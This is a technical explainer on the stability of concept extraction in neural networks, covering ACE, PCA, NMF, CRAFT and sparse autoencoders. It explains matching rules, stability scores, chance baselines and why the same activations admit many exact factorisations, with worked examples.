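# Does repeating concept extraction on a neural network give the same concepts?

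## How concepts are extracted from a network, and what can vary between runs

Concept extraction is a family of techniques for describing what a trained neural network computes. Each layer of the network turns an input, such as a photograph, into a long list of numbers, and a single number rarely means anything to a person. An extraction method takes one layer's lists for many inputs and searches for a set of directions it can combine to rebuild them. People then look at the inputs in which each direction is strongest and give it a name, such as rabbit ears, grass or car wheel. These named directions are called concepts, and researchers use them to explain a model's classifications, look for hidden biases and steer its output.

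Most extraction methods involve random choices, so a second run on the same network may not give the same concepts. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained two identical sparse autoencoders (a kind of extraction method, explained below) on the same vision data and ranked the concepts each one returned for "rabbit". The second most important concept in one run had no close counterpart in the other. Its best match had a cosine similarity of 0.58, an angle of about 55 degrees, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Two random directions in a space of several hundred dimensions would score close to 0, so the two vectors have some similarity, but too little to call them the same concept.

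### Activations, concept vectors and codes

The numbers that a network computes at one layer for one input are the input's activations. If the layer has $p$ numbers and there are $n$ inputs, the activations fill a matrix $A$ with $n$ rows and $p$ columns. An extraction method approximates this matrix as a product of two others:

$$A \approx UV^\top$$

The $m$ columns of $V$ are the concept vectors, which together form the dictionary. Each one is a direction in the layer's $p$-dimensional space. A row of $U$ holds the codes of one input, which are the amounts of each concept vector in that input's activations.

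Suppose a layer produces three numbers per input, and that "ears" is the vector (1, 0, 1) and "grass" is the vector (0, 2, 1). An image with activations (2, 2, 3) is then two parts ears and one part grass, because 2·(1, 0, 1) + 1·(0, 2, 1) = (2, 2, 3), so its codes are (2, 1).

Nobody hands the method the vectors or the codes. It has to find both, by making the squared error of the reconstruction as small as possible:

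$$\min_{U,V} \|A - UV^\top\|_F^2$$

The double bars with the subscript $F$ stand for the Frobenius norm, whose square is the sum of the squared entries of the matrix. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, pointed out that methods regarded as quite different all solve this one problem, with different constraints on $U$ and $V$. Without constraints, many different pairs of $U$ and $V$ fit the same activations equally well.

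### One formula, several constraints

In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019), Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues built their method, ACE, on k-means, an algorithm that sorts points into a chosen number of clusters. They took 50 random images of a class and cut each image up three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments. They padded every segment with grey to the size of a full image and passed it through Inception-V3, an image classifier. K-means then sorted the segments' activations into 25 clusters. For each cluster they kept the 40 segments nearest the centre as examples of the concept, and they threw out clusters whose segments came from only one or a few images. In terms of the formula, each row of $U$ has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and the concept vectors are the cluster centres. The invented image above would therefore have to join one cluster, and could not be part ears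 and part grass.

Principal component analysis (PCA) removes that restriction but requires the concept vectors to have length 1 and be at right angles to each other ($V^\top V = I$). The first vector points in the direction along which the activations vary most, the second captures the most remaining variation, and so on. For a given number of concepts, no other factorisation has a smaller squared error. But PCA's codes can be negative, and it is hard to interpret a negative amount of a concept such as ears.

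Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) forbids negative entries in both $U$ and $V$, so concepts can only add up and never cancel, which tends to produce parts of objects. Two well-known methods, ICE and CRAFT, rely on it. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) presented ICE in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* as a framework that accepts any factorisation. They tried k-means, PCA and NMF, and recommended NMF. The 2023 paper by Fel and colleagues puts ICE next to NMF in its version of the formula, but the 2025 paper by Fel and colleagues puts it next to PCA, presumably because PCA was one of the factorisations tried in 2020. *Archetypal SAEs*, a blog post by Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) about the same work as the 2025 paper, leaves ICE off the PCA line.

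ICE and CRAFT still differ in what they put into the rows of $A$. A convolutional network (the usual kind of image classifier when both methods appeared) computes a grid of activation vectors, one for each region of the image. ICE makes each position on the grid a separate row. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) instead cuts crops out of the images and averages the grid for each crop into one row. It also uses the images that the model assigns to the class, including those it misclassifies, because the aim is to explain the model rather than the labels.

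The rabbit example comes from the newest of these methods, the sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a small network whose encoder computes codes from the activations, usually in a single layer, and whose decoder multiplies the codes by the dictionary to rebuild the activations. $U$ must be the encoder's output, and each row may have only a few non-zero entries. A TopK SAE enforces this sparsity by keeping the $k$ largest codes and setting the rest to zero. The dictionary is large. Fel and colleagues normally used five times as many concept vectors as the layer has numbers, so 3,840 vectors for a layer of 768. Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, fits the encoder and dictionary together, which lets SAEs handle more data than the older solvers can.

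An SAE's encoder estimates the codes for each input in one pass rather than optimising them, and the estimates can be inaccurate even when the dictionary is good. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Beyond SAEs*, using synthetic activations made from known concept vectors and codes. In one setting, an SAE with a simple encoder found the vectors almost perfectly, but its codes had a correlation of only 0.83 with the true ones. Optimising the codes for each input with the same dictionary raised the correlation to 0.975. An SAE run therefore returns both a dictionary and a rule for estimating codes from activations, and a second run can differ in either.

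| Method | How it solves the problem | Constraint on the codes $U$ | Constraint on the concept vectors $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | k-means | a single 1 per row, zeros elsewhere | none; they end up as cluster centres |
| PCA | directions of greatest variance | none | length 1, at right angles |
| ICE, CRAFT | NMF | no negative entries | no negative entries |
| SAE | gradient descent | output of the encoder, few non-zero entries per row | usually length 1 |

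After a method extracts concepts, a second step scores how much each one contributes to the model's output. This step is needed because a concept can help rebuild the activations without influencing the output. Fel and colleagues (2023) give the example of a St Bernard on a lawn, where "grass" may describe the activations well although the network would recognise the dog without it. ACE uses a score called TCAV, which is the fraction of the class's images whose class score rises when the activations are shifted slightly in the direction of the concept. CRAFT uses Sobol indices, which estimate how much of the variation in the output comes from a concept, alone or together with others. Both scores are calculated for a fixed dictionary of concepts, so a ranking such as "second most important for rabbit" applies only to one run's dictionary and can change if a rerun changes the dictionary.

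### What can change between two runs

Two people who extract concepts from the same layer of the same network can still use different random seeds, samples of inputs, sources of inputs, numbers of concepts and extraction methods.

Changing the seed is the mildest of these changes. The seed sets the starting centres in k-means, the starting matrices in NMF when these are random, and the initial weights of an SAE. Standard PCA has no random starting point, so it gives the same vectors every time on the same activations, up to sign and barring exact ties in variance. In their main test of stability, Fel and colleagues trained each method four times, changing only the seed.

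The sample of images matters for every method, including PCA. ACE starts with 50 random images of a class, and ImageNet, the data set used in most of this work, has roughly 1,280 training images per class. Two analysts who each draw 50 at random will share about two images on average. Both might report "the network's concepts for police van" without noticing that they had used almost entirely different images.

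The same photographs can yield different probe data, depending on how they are prepared. ACE's grey padding produces pictures unlike anything in the network's training set. Fel and colleagues switched to crops in CRAFT because padding can introduce artefacts, whereas modern networks are often trained on crops. An ACE run and a CRAFT run therefore start from different activations, before any factorisation begins. Changing the data set, say from ImageNet to medical scans, alters the activations even more.

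The number of concepts, which Zhang and colleagues varied from 5 to 50, affects some methods more than others. When it rises from ten to eleven, PCA keeps the first ten concepts and adds one, while NMF refits all eleven together, so the original ten may change. The choice of number is often subjective. Ghorbani and colleagues used 25 clusters, but they also tried an algorithm that sets the number automatically, and it typically produced between 30 and 70.

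Changing the method, or a setting such as the sparsity of an SAE, changes the problem that the run solves. NMF and PCA may well give different concepts for rabbits, but this is less worrying than a difference between two seeds, because the two methods solve different problems. Choi and colleagues note that published results on SAE consistency are also hard to compare, because the studies differ in dictionary size, sparsity and training procedure. If several of these change at once, a comparison can show that the results differ but not which change caused the difference.

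Retraining the network itself is a different experiment from repeating the extraction. New weights give new activations, so two dictionaries may differ because the networks differ, even if the extraction worked perfectly both times. In the SAE literature, a "training run" usually means training the SAE while the network under study stays unchanged.

### Stable, identifiable, faithful, interpretable

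Stability is the degree to which separate runs return the same concepts after their vectors are paired up. High stability alone is easy to achieve. A procedure that draws ten random directions once and returns them as "the concepts" for every network of the right width is perfectly stable. But nothing in the activations distinguishes those directions from others, no one could name them, and they reveal nothing about how any network works.

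Identifiability means that the data and the method's assumptions allow only one solution, up to order and scale. It is a property of the problem, not of any single run, so runs can fail to reach the best solution even when there is only one. In k-means, for example, one clustering usually has the lowest error, but the standard algorithm starts from random centres, improves them step by step and can stop at a worse clustering, which may differ between runs. If the inputs are pure noise images, the clusters will also mean nothing to a person, and a few cluster centres will poorly approximate what the network computes.

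SAEs can fail in a similar way. In their hardest test with equally frequent concepts, Choi and colleagues made synthetic activations by mixing 12,288 known vectors. A TopK SAE found vectors with an average cosine similarity of only 0.18 to the true ones. The data did contain the information needed, because a method that optimises the codes for each input recovered nearly all the true vectors from data of the same kind.

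Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, define "identifiable" more strictly. An SAE is identifiable in their sense if independent trainings on unlimited data are guaranteed to give nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same codes, up to order and sign. An SAE whose training can get stuck at different solutions fails this definition, even if the best solution is unique. The definition includes codes because two runs could agree on every concept vector and still disagree on whether a given photograph contains "grass". The paper proves that, for some dictionaries, two encoders can rebuild the activations equally well yet mark different concepts as present in some inputs.

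Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model actually computes. Zhang and colleagues tested one aspect of it by replacing the activations with their reconstruction $UV^\top$, running the rest of the network, and counting how often the prediction stayed the same. PCA did best. But randomly rotating PCA's concept vectors, and rotating the codes to match, leaves $UV^\top$ unchanged, so the predictions and the score stay the same. Each rotation gives different concept vectors, and each vector is likely to be a blend that no one can name. A high score on this test therefore supports the reconstruction as a whole, but not any particular concept in it.

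Interpretability concerns whether people can tell what a concept is and whether they agree with one another. Ghorbani and colleagues showed 30 participants sets of six images and asked them to pick the odd one out. Participants were right 99% of the time with ACE's concepts and 97% with concepts that humans had labelled by hand. Zhang and colleagues showed people an image with one concept highlighted and asked which of five explanations it belonged to, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. For one of their networks, people chose correctly 74.4% of the time with NMF's concepts and 37.8% with those of PCA, the method with the best fidelity. Their confidence was almost the same for both, at 77.7% and 78.3%, so people who could not identify the PCA concepts did not seem to realize it.

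Readable concepts can also mislead because the concepts that make sense to humans need not be the ones a model uses to classify, as Fel and colleagues warn in the CRAFT paper. A run might return a "grass" concept for St Bernards that any participant would label correctly. If the network doesn't use that concept, an explanation based on grass is wrong, and the next run may not return grass at all. The tests with human participants would not reveal this variation either, because each test presents the concepts from a single run.

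Agreement between runs and recovery of the true concepts are separate but related properties. If two runs return different dictionaries, at least one of them has failed to find the true set of concepts, if there is one. Nelson and colleagues therefore treat agreement between runs as a precondition for recovering the truth. The synthetic data of Choi and colleagues allow a direct check. Across methods and settings, agreement between seeds correlated with recovery of the true vectors (0.90) and even more strongly with recovery of the true codes (0.99). All the methods in that comparison were fitted to the data, however, whereas the file of ten stored directions would have scored perfectly on agreement and close to zero on recovery.

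## Deciding whether two runs found the same concept

Comparing two runs requires a rule for pairing their concepts and another for how similar a pair must be to count as the same concept. Researchers use different versions of both rules, and the choice can change the answer greatly. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) scored one set of SAEs trained on images of handwritten digits and found that 48% of the concepts reappeared under another seed by a lenient count, but only 1.7% by a strict one.

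### Pairing concepts whose order is arbitrary

An extraction returns its concepts as a numbered list, but the numbers carry no information. The reconstruction is a sum with one term per concept,

$$UV^\top = \sum_{j=1}^{m} u_j v_j^\top,$$

where $v_j$ is a concept vector and $u_j$ is its column of codes, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. This property is called permutation symmetry. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, illustrate it with a shuffled copy of an SAE, in which each encoder vector moves together with its decoder vector. The copy computes the same function and contains the same concepts, yet comparing number 1 with number 1, number 2 with number 2 and so on would show almost no agreement. PCA is a partial exception because it sorts its vectors by variance, but two vectors with nearly equal variance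 can swap places when the sample of images changes.

Length is arbitrary too, since doubling a concept vector and halving its codes leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Researchers therefore compare directions, using cosine similarity.

Suppose two runs return three concepts each, with these cosines between them:

| | x (run 2) | y (run 2) | z (run 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a (run 1)** | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
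| **b (run 1)** | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| **c (run 1)** | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The simplest rule pairs each concept in one run with its nearest neighbour in the other, but the score depends on which run comes first. Starting from run 1, the best cosines are 0.95, 0.80 and 0.30, so the mean is 0.68 and two of the three concepts clear the usual threshold of 0.7. However, this pairs both a and b with x. Starting from run 2, the best cosines are 0.95, 0.40 and 0.30, so the mean falls to 0.55 and only one concept clears the threshold.

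One-to-one matching removes this problem by allowing each concept only one partner. Of the six ways to pair the concepts, a–x, b–y, c–z has the highest total, 1.65. The mean is 0.55 and there is one shared concept, whichever run comes first.

A real dictionary has too many possible pairings to try them all. For 16,384 concepts, the number of pairings has more than 60,000 digits. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without trying each one. It converts each cosine to a distance, 1 minus the cosine, so the best pairing has the smallest total distance. Every pairing takes exactly one entry from each row and column, so subtracting a number from a whole row or column lowers every pairing's total equally and doesn't change which is smallest. The algorithm keeps adjusting rows and columns, never letting an entry fall below zero, until it can build a complete pairing out of zeros. No other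 pairing can then have a smaller total. In the example, the first round of subtractions leaves a and b with their only zeros under x. A further adjustment of 0.30 creates a zero for b under y, which completes the pairing.

Because the algorithm maximises the total cosine similarity, it can leave the closest pair unmatched. Suppose concept A from one run has cosines of 0.9 and 0.8 with concepts X and Y from the other run, while concept B has cosines of 0.8 and 0.1 with them. Matching the closest pair first, A with X, leaves B with Y, for a total of 1.0. The algorithm instead matches A with Y and B with X, for a total of 1.6.

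In the three-concept example, whether run 2 found b again depends on what the analyst wants to know. Run 2 does contain a concept similar to b, since x is 37 degrees from it. But x is also 18 degrees from a, so a and b are at most 55 degrees apart, and run 1 has two overlapping concepts roughly where run 2 has one. One-to-one matching penalises this difference, while nearest-neighbour matching ignores it, at least when it matches each concept in run 1 to the nearest one in run 2.

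With large SAEs, the two rules usually give similar results. Paulo and Belrose found that the vast majority of concepts had the same cosine under both. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026) checked their nearest-neighbour matching against the Hungarian algorithm, and the two sets of matched concepts overlapped almost completely (0.978, where 1 means identical sets).

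### Scores for a whole dictionary

The mean maximum cosine averages the nearest-neighbour cosines:

$$\text{MMC}(V,V') = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_j \cos(v_i, v'_j)$$

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, trace its use for SAEs to a 2022 report by Sharkey, Braun and a co-author who signs as beren. The average matched cosine uses the one-to-one pairing instead. In their 2025 paper, Fel and colleagues define stability as

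$$\text{Stability}(V,V') = \max_{\Pi} \frac{1}{m}\operatorname{Tr}(V^\top V' \Pi),$$

rewritten here with concept vectors of length 1 as columns. $\Pi$ reorders the columns of $V'$ and may flip their signs, and the trace, Tr, adds up the cosines of the resulting pairs.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient, or PW-MCC:

$$\text{PW-MCC}(V,V') = \frac{1}{m}\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{|\langle v_i, v'_{\pi(i)}\rangle|}{\|v_i\|\,\|v'_{\pi(i)}\|}$$

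Here $\pi$ is a one-to-one pairing. Despite the name, the formula uses only cosines between vectors, not correlations between codes. It gives the same score as Fel and colleagues' stability for any two dictionaries of equal size, because choosing the best sign for each pair is equivalent to taking the absolute value of its cosine.

Ignoring the sign makes sense for PCA, where a vector and its opposite are interchangeable. It makes less sense for an SAE, because its codes cannot be negative, so a concept vector and its opposite describe different things. Brzozowski and Chung keep the sign, as do Gerasimov and colleagues. Some papers also report a distance, 1 minus the cosine, so that lower is better. In the "stability" column of the 2023 paper by Fel and colleagues, lower numbers are better, but in the 2025 paper's "stability" column, higher numbers are better.

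An average also depends on which pairs it includes. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 concept vectors on synthetic data made from 80 known ones. The SAEs matched the known vectors with an average cosine of 0.95, but matched each other at only 0.77. Song and colleagues attribute the gap to selection ambiguity: with spare capacity, several learned vectors can match one true vector well, and runs differ in which of them they learn. Part of the gap also arises because the comparison with the known vectors uses only the 80 best pairs and drops the other 80 learned vectors, while the comparison between runs includes all 160.

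### Counting shared concepts

Many studies count a concept as found in both runs if its match has a cosine of 0.7 or more. Two vectors with a cosine of 0.7 are about 46 degrees apart, and slightly more than half of each vector's squared length comes from the component perpendicular to the other. The choice of 0.7 has no theoretical basis. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of stable concepts fell as they raised the threshold, for every type of SAE they tested. The ranking of the types stayed the same, so comparisons between types are more reliable than any single percentage.

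Paulo and Belrose use a stricter rule. In an SAE, each concept vector (also called a decoder vector) comes with an encoder vector, which determines how strongly the concept responds to an input. They run the Hungarian algorithm once on the decoder vectors and once on the encoder vectors. A concept counts as shared only if both pairings give it the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7. This rule produced the 1.7% in the handwritten-digit experiment. The 48% came from nearest neighbours among decoder vectors alone.

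Agreement between the encoder and decoder pairings is weak evidence that two runs found the same concept unless the cosines are also known. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) state as a corollary in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* that the two pairings can pick the same partner while both cosines stay below any given threshold. This is possible because a pairing depends only on how the cosines compare with one another. For example, dividing every entry in the table above by three leaves the best pairing unchanged, though the highest cosine drops from 0.95 to 0.32.

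Pairing concepts by their encoder vectors and pairing them by their decoder vectors can give the same matches for 100% of the concepts, even when the matched vectors have a cosine of only 0.3. In one example, the first run's dictionary consists of orthogonal vectors of length 1. Each vector in the second run's dictionary is 0.3 times one of these originals plus 0.954 times a new unit vector, and the new unit vectors are orthogonal to all the originals and to each other. Each vector in the second dictionary then has length 1, a cosine of 0.3 with its own original and a cosine of 0 with every other original. If the encoder vectors equal the decoder vectors in both runs, both pairings match every vector to its own original. The same construction works for any smaller positive cosine.

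The encoder and decoder pairings can agree on a match even when the two concepts are different. When Ghosh and colleagues compared an SAE trained on little data with one trained on much more, the pairings agreed for 66.6% of the concepts, but only 2.2% passed the strict rule. In another such comparison, both pairings matched a concept for words about cancer and other medical topics with a concept for mathematical expressions and code snippets.

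Two of the three printed example pairs have the same number in both dictionaries (2782 with 2782, and 1507 with 1507). Each dictionary has at least 16,384 concepts, so these matches would be very unlikely if the runs had started from different random weights. The runs probably started from the same weights, which could help the pairings agree even where the vectors have moved far apart.

### A score for each concept

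All these scores describe a pair of dictionaries, whereas a user often wants to know about one concept. Gerasimov and colleagues therefore estimate a reappearance probability. They choose one run as the anchor and count how many of $N$ other runs contain a vector close to the anchor's concept $i$:

$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j \cos\big(v_i^{(0)}, v_j^{(k)}\big) \ge 0.7\Big\}$$

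The bold 1 equals 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. In their main experiment they trained 96 SAEs, so $N$ was 95. They call a concept stable if its estimate is at least 0.95, which means it reappears in at least 91 of the other runs, and unstable if its estimate is at most 0.05, which means it reappears in at most 4.

The estimate needs many runs. With 95 runs, its standard error is at most about 0.05. With three, it can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and a concept that reappears half the time has a one in eight chance of appearing in all three and looking perfectly stable.

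### What an average near 0.5 means

Fel and colleagues (2025) report a stability of 0.542 for a TopK SAE on the vision model DINOv2. As a first approximation, they interpret a value around 0.5 as half the concepts remaining and half being new and at right angles to the old ones. But the average would also be 0.5 if every concept came back rotated by 60 degrees. An analyst who found a "rabbit ears" concept would have an even chance of seeing it again if half the concepts remained, but would not get it back intact if they had all rotated.

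Only the distribution of the matched cosines can distinguish these possibilities. The same table lists a maximum cosine of 0.993, apparently for the best-matching pair, so at least one concept reappeared almost unchanged. But the dictionary has about 2,000 concepts, so this is little evidence about the rest.

Paulo and Belrose plotted the full distribution for two SAEs on a small language model and found two peaks, one of close matches and one of "orphans" whose assigned partners were largely unrelated. Gerasimov and colleagues found a similar split in how likely concepts were to reappear. The mean probability was about 0.75, but few concepts were near it. Many reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none. For these SAEs, it is roughly right to say that some concepts return and others do not.

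Two studies could report nearly the same average matched cosine even if their concepts matched in quite different ways. In the comparison by Ghosh and colleagues, the average was 0.454, not far from the figure on DINOv2, yet only 2.2% of the concepts passed the strict rule. Most of them seem to have come back partially. In a similar comparison on another language model, 34% of concepts passed the strict rule with the threshold set at 0.3, 7% at 0.5 and 1% at 0.7.

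### How high a cosine chance can produce

The cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions is approximately normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d}$. Its average absolute value is $\sqrt{2/(\pi d)}$, or about 0.035 for $d = 512$, which Jedryszek and Crook give as a baseline. This baseline is right for two vectors picked in advance, but too low for a matching rule that searches a whole dictionary for the best candidate, because the best of many random cosines is larger than the average.

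The probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $t$ falls roughly as $e^{-t^2/2}$. Among $K$ random candidates, about $K e^{-t^2/2}$ exceed $t$, and this number drops to one at $t = \sqrt{2\ln K}$. Multiplying by the standard deviation gives

$$\text{best cosine by chance} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2\ln K}{d}}.$$

For 16,384 candidates in 768 dimensions this is 0.16. The approximation runs a little high, and a more exact calculation gives 0.14.

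If the repeated concepts match perfectly and the others score 0.16 by chance, an average of 0.5 means that about 40% of the concepts repeated, since 0.4 · 1 + 0.6 · 0.16 ≈ 0.5.

Two random directions in 768 dimensions are very unlikely to have a cosine of 0.7, which is 19 standard deviations above zero. But concept vectors are often not scattered randomly around zero, because activations can have a large average that carries over to vectors built from them. Brzozowski and Chung computed k-means cluster centres for activations of a language model and of DINOv2. Centres of different clusters from the same set had an average cosine of 0.362 for the language model and 0.298 for DINOv2. After subtracting the mean activation, both averages were almost exactly zero. If a shared offset alone gives two concept vectors a cosine of 0.362, they can reach 0.7 even when the parts that distinguish them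 have a cosine of only 0.53 (assuming those parts are equally long and at right angles to the offset).

Non-negative vectors have a still higher baseline, because all their entries push the cosine up. Suppose the entries are half-normal, meaning the absolute values of independent standard normal numbers. The average entry is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ and the average squared entry is 1, so in high dimensions

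$$\cos(v, v') \approx \frac{\sqrt{2/\pi}\cdot\sqrt{2/\pi}}{1} = \frac{2}{\pi} \approx 0.64.$$

NMF concept vectors are non-negative by definition, and k-means centres are too if the activations are. Two unrelated NMF concepts could therefore have a cosine similarity of 0.64, while two unrelated SAE concepts would have one near 0. If we rescale so that this baseline is 0 and a perfect match is 1, a cosine of 0.7 becomes only 0.17. The baseline drops to 0.32 if half the entries in each vector are zero, in random positions. Because the baseline depends on how many entries are zero, no single correction works for every NMF dictionary. Comparing uncorrected cosines for NMF and PCA favours NMF.

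Measuring the chance level on the actual dictionaries is safer. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, kept the trained SAEs and paired each sampled concept with another concept's partner. None of the 4,608 permuted pairs passed the test described below. Gerasimov and colleagues instead repeated the SAE training on a language model with random weights. The share of stable concepts fell sharply at a wide range of thresholds, even though automatically written descriptions of the concepts could still score well.

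### Direction, inputs and written descriptions

Two concepts can point in the same direction and still be active on different inputs. Li tested matched concepts from different runs by removing them from DINOv2 and SigLIP, two vision models that represent an image as a grid of patches. Li subtracted one concept's contribution from every patch at one layer, ran the remaining layers and recorded how the output changed, then did the same with the concept's match. The pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change.

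As a check, Li made copies of trained SAEs that kept every decoder vector but redistributed the encoder vectors among the concepts. Matching by direction paired every concept with the one that had the same decoder vector, at a cosine of 1, so a stability score based on decoder vectors alone would have been perfect. But none of the 640 sampled pairs passed, because the concepts in the copies responded to different patches.

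A formula shows what else has to match. A concept contributes $u v^\top$ to the activations, its codes times its vector. For vectors of length 1, the squared difference between two contributions, divided by the squared size of the first, is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho.$$

Here $c$ is the cosine between the two concept vectors, and $\rho$ is the cosine between their codes on the same inputs. The ratio $r$ is the length of the second column of codes divided by the length of the first. If the vectors and the lengths of the code columns match but the concepts are never active on the same input, then $c = r = 1$ and $\rho = 0$, and the error is 2. Removing nothing the second time would give a smaller error of 1.

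The 0.7 cosine threshold may be enough to recognise a related concept in another run, but not to use the two concepts interchangeably. With ideal codes, the formula gives a minimum error of $1 - c^2$, which is 0.51 at a cosine of 0.7. Reducing the error to 0.25 requires a cosine of at least 0.87. This error applies at the layer where the concept is removed, not at the model's output, but Li found that it predicted the result of the output test for nearly every pair. A rule using only the vectors' directions predicted the result almost as well once Li had fitted its thresholds, and the fitted cosine threshold for decoder vectors was 0.96. At one layer of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs with both encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7 failed the test.

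Matching concepts by inputs alone can also mislead. If one run finds "rabbit ears" and another finds "rabbit whiskers", the same photographs would rank highest for both, although the two vectors could be at right angles. Comparing codes patch by patch would help distinguish these concepts, but not properties that always occur in the same place, such as the colour and texture of fur.

Comparing written descriptions comes closest to what people mean by "the same concept". Song and colleagues had a language model describe matched concepts from two SAEs and rate the similarity of the descriptions from 1 to 10. Pairs whose directions had a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.28, those between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.12, and those below 0.11 averaged 1.71, with 20 pairs in each band. So, at least at the extremes, comparing directions usually leads to the same conclusion as comparing descriptions.

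Descriptions are too coarse to identify a concept. In a table of examples by Paulo and Belrose, one SAE has a concept described as "punctuation marks" and another described as punctuation marks or short words that connect or separate clauses. Someone matching by description could pair either with a punctuation concept from another run. Both descriptions were also poor at predicting where their concept was active, scoring 0.49 and 0.46 on a test where guessing would score about 0.5.

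Ratings from a judging model also add noise because they fluctuate, so *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026), which matches concepts between layers of a language model by meaning, repeats each evaluation five times. Li also wanted to know whether concepts that pass the removal test keep their names in the other run, but could name too few concepts from the images' object labels to tell.

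## Why the same activations have many exact factorisations

Two runs can return different concepts even when both have made the reconstruction error as small as possible. The cause is a short piece of algebra. Take any factorisation $UV^\top$ with $m$ concepts, and any invertible $m \times m$ matrix $Q$ (one whose effect a second matrix, $Q^{-1}$, undoes). Then

$$UV^\top = (UQ)(Q^{-1}V^\top),$$

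because $Q$ and $Q^{-1}$ cancel in the middle. $UQ$ is a new set of codes and the rows of $Q^{-1}V^\top$ are new concept vectors, but their product is the same matrix as before. Whichever pair of matrices fits the data, the altered pair fits equally well, as Fu, Huang and colleagues (2018) point out in *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics*. The first fit need not be perfect. If $UV^\top$ misses a fifth of the variation in the activations, every altered version misses the same fifth, so the reconstruction error gives no reason to prefer one over another.

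If $Q$ has a single non-zero entry in each row and column, it only reorders and rescales the concepts. Fu and colleagues call these changes unavoidable but inconsequential.

Any other $Q$ makes at least one new concept vector a mixture of old ones. $Q$ has $m^2$ entries, and $m of them only set the scales, which leaves $m(m-1)$ independent ways to mix: 2 for a pair of concepts and 600 for a dictionary of 25. More inputs of the same kind do not narrow the choice of $Q$. In *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, Squires and Ravikumar (2026) assume that the whole distribution of activations is known, and still find that every invertible $Q$ is possible if the only other assumption is that activations are a linear, one-to-one function of the concepts.

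### Three images, two sets of concepts

Suppose a layer has two numbers, and three images have the activations (2, 1), (1, 2) and (3, 3). Run 1 returns the concepts (1, 0) and (0, 1). Run 2 returns (2, 1) and (1, 2). Both fit exactly:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\\3&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\\3&3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

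In each product, the codes are on the left and the concept vectors are the rows on the right. The matrix that turns run 1 into run 2 is

$$Q=\frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both solutions are valid under NMF because no code or concept vector has a negative entry. A method that favours sparse codes would return run 2's solution, which has four non-zero codes while the other has six, but that preference is built into the method rather than derived from the activations.

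An analyst comparing the two runs would probably not notice a problem. Each concept in run 1 has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with its match in run 2, so both count as found again under the usual threshold of 0.7. The matched columns of codes are even closer, with a cosine similarity of 0.94.

There are infinitely many solutions besides these two. Gillis and Rajkó (2022), in *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, describe a geometric picture that shows them all. Dividing each activation vector by its sum places it on a line from 0 to 1, at the first number's share of the total. The three images are at 2/3, 1/3 and 1/2. Non-negative concept vectors must lie on the same line, and non-negative codes require the images to lie between them. One concept can be anywhere from 2/3 to 1 and the other anywhere from 0 to 1/3. Run 1's concepts are at the outer ends of these ranges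 and run 2's are at the inner ends. With three concepts, the line becomes a flat region, and the task is to fit a triangle around the images that stays inside the region.

### Importance scores depend on the factorisation

Now let the layer feed a linear output with weights (2, −1), so the class score is twice the first number minus the second. A concept's contribution to the score is its code multiplied by the score of its vector. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) score 2 and −1, while (2, 1) and (1, 2) score 3 and 0.

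| Image | Class score | Run 1: (1, 0) | Run 1: (0, 1) | Run 2: (2, 1) | Run 2: (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 3 | 4 | −1 | 3 | 0 |
| (1, 2) | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| (3, 3) | 3 | 6 | −3 | 3 | 0 |

For the second image, run 1 gives two concepts whose contributions cancel out, while run 2 gives two that have no effect. For the third image, the second concept counts against the class in run 1 and has no effect in run 2. The contributions always add up to the correct score, so checking the totals against the network's output would not reveal the disagreement.

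A better importance method would not remove it either. In a 2023 paper on unifying extraction methods, Fel and colleagues prove that four importance methods are optimal on three tests of faithfulness when the output is linear in the activations. One of them, occlusion, removes a concept and records the change in the score. Here occlusion gives exactly the numbers in the table for both runs. The proof compares rankings only within a given dictionary, so it gives no reason to prefer one run's account to the other's.

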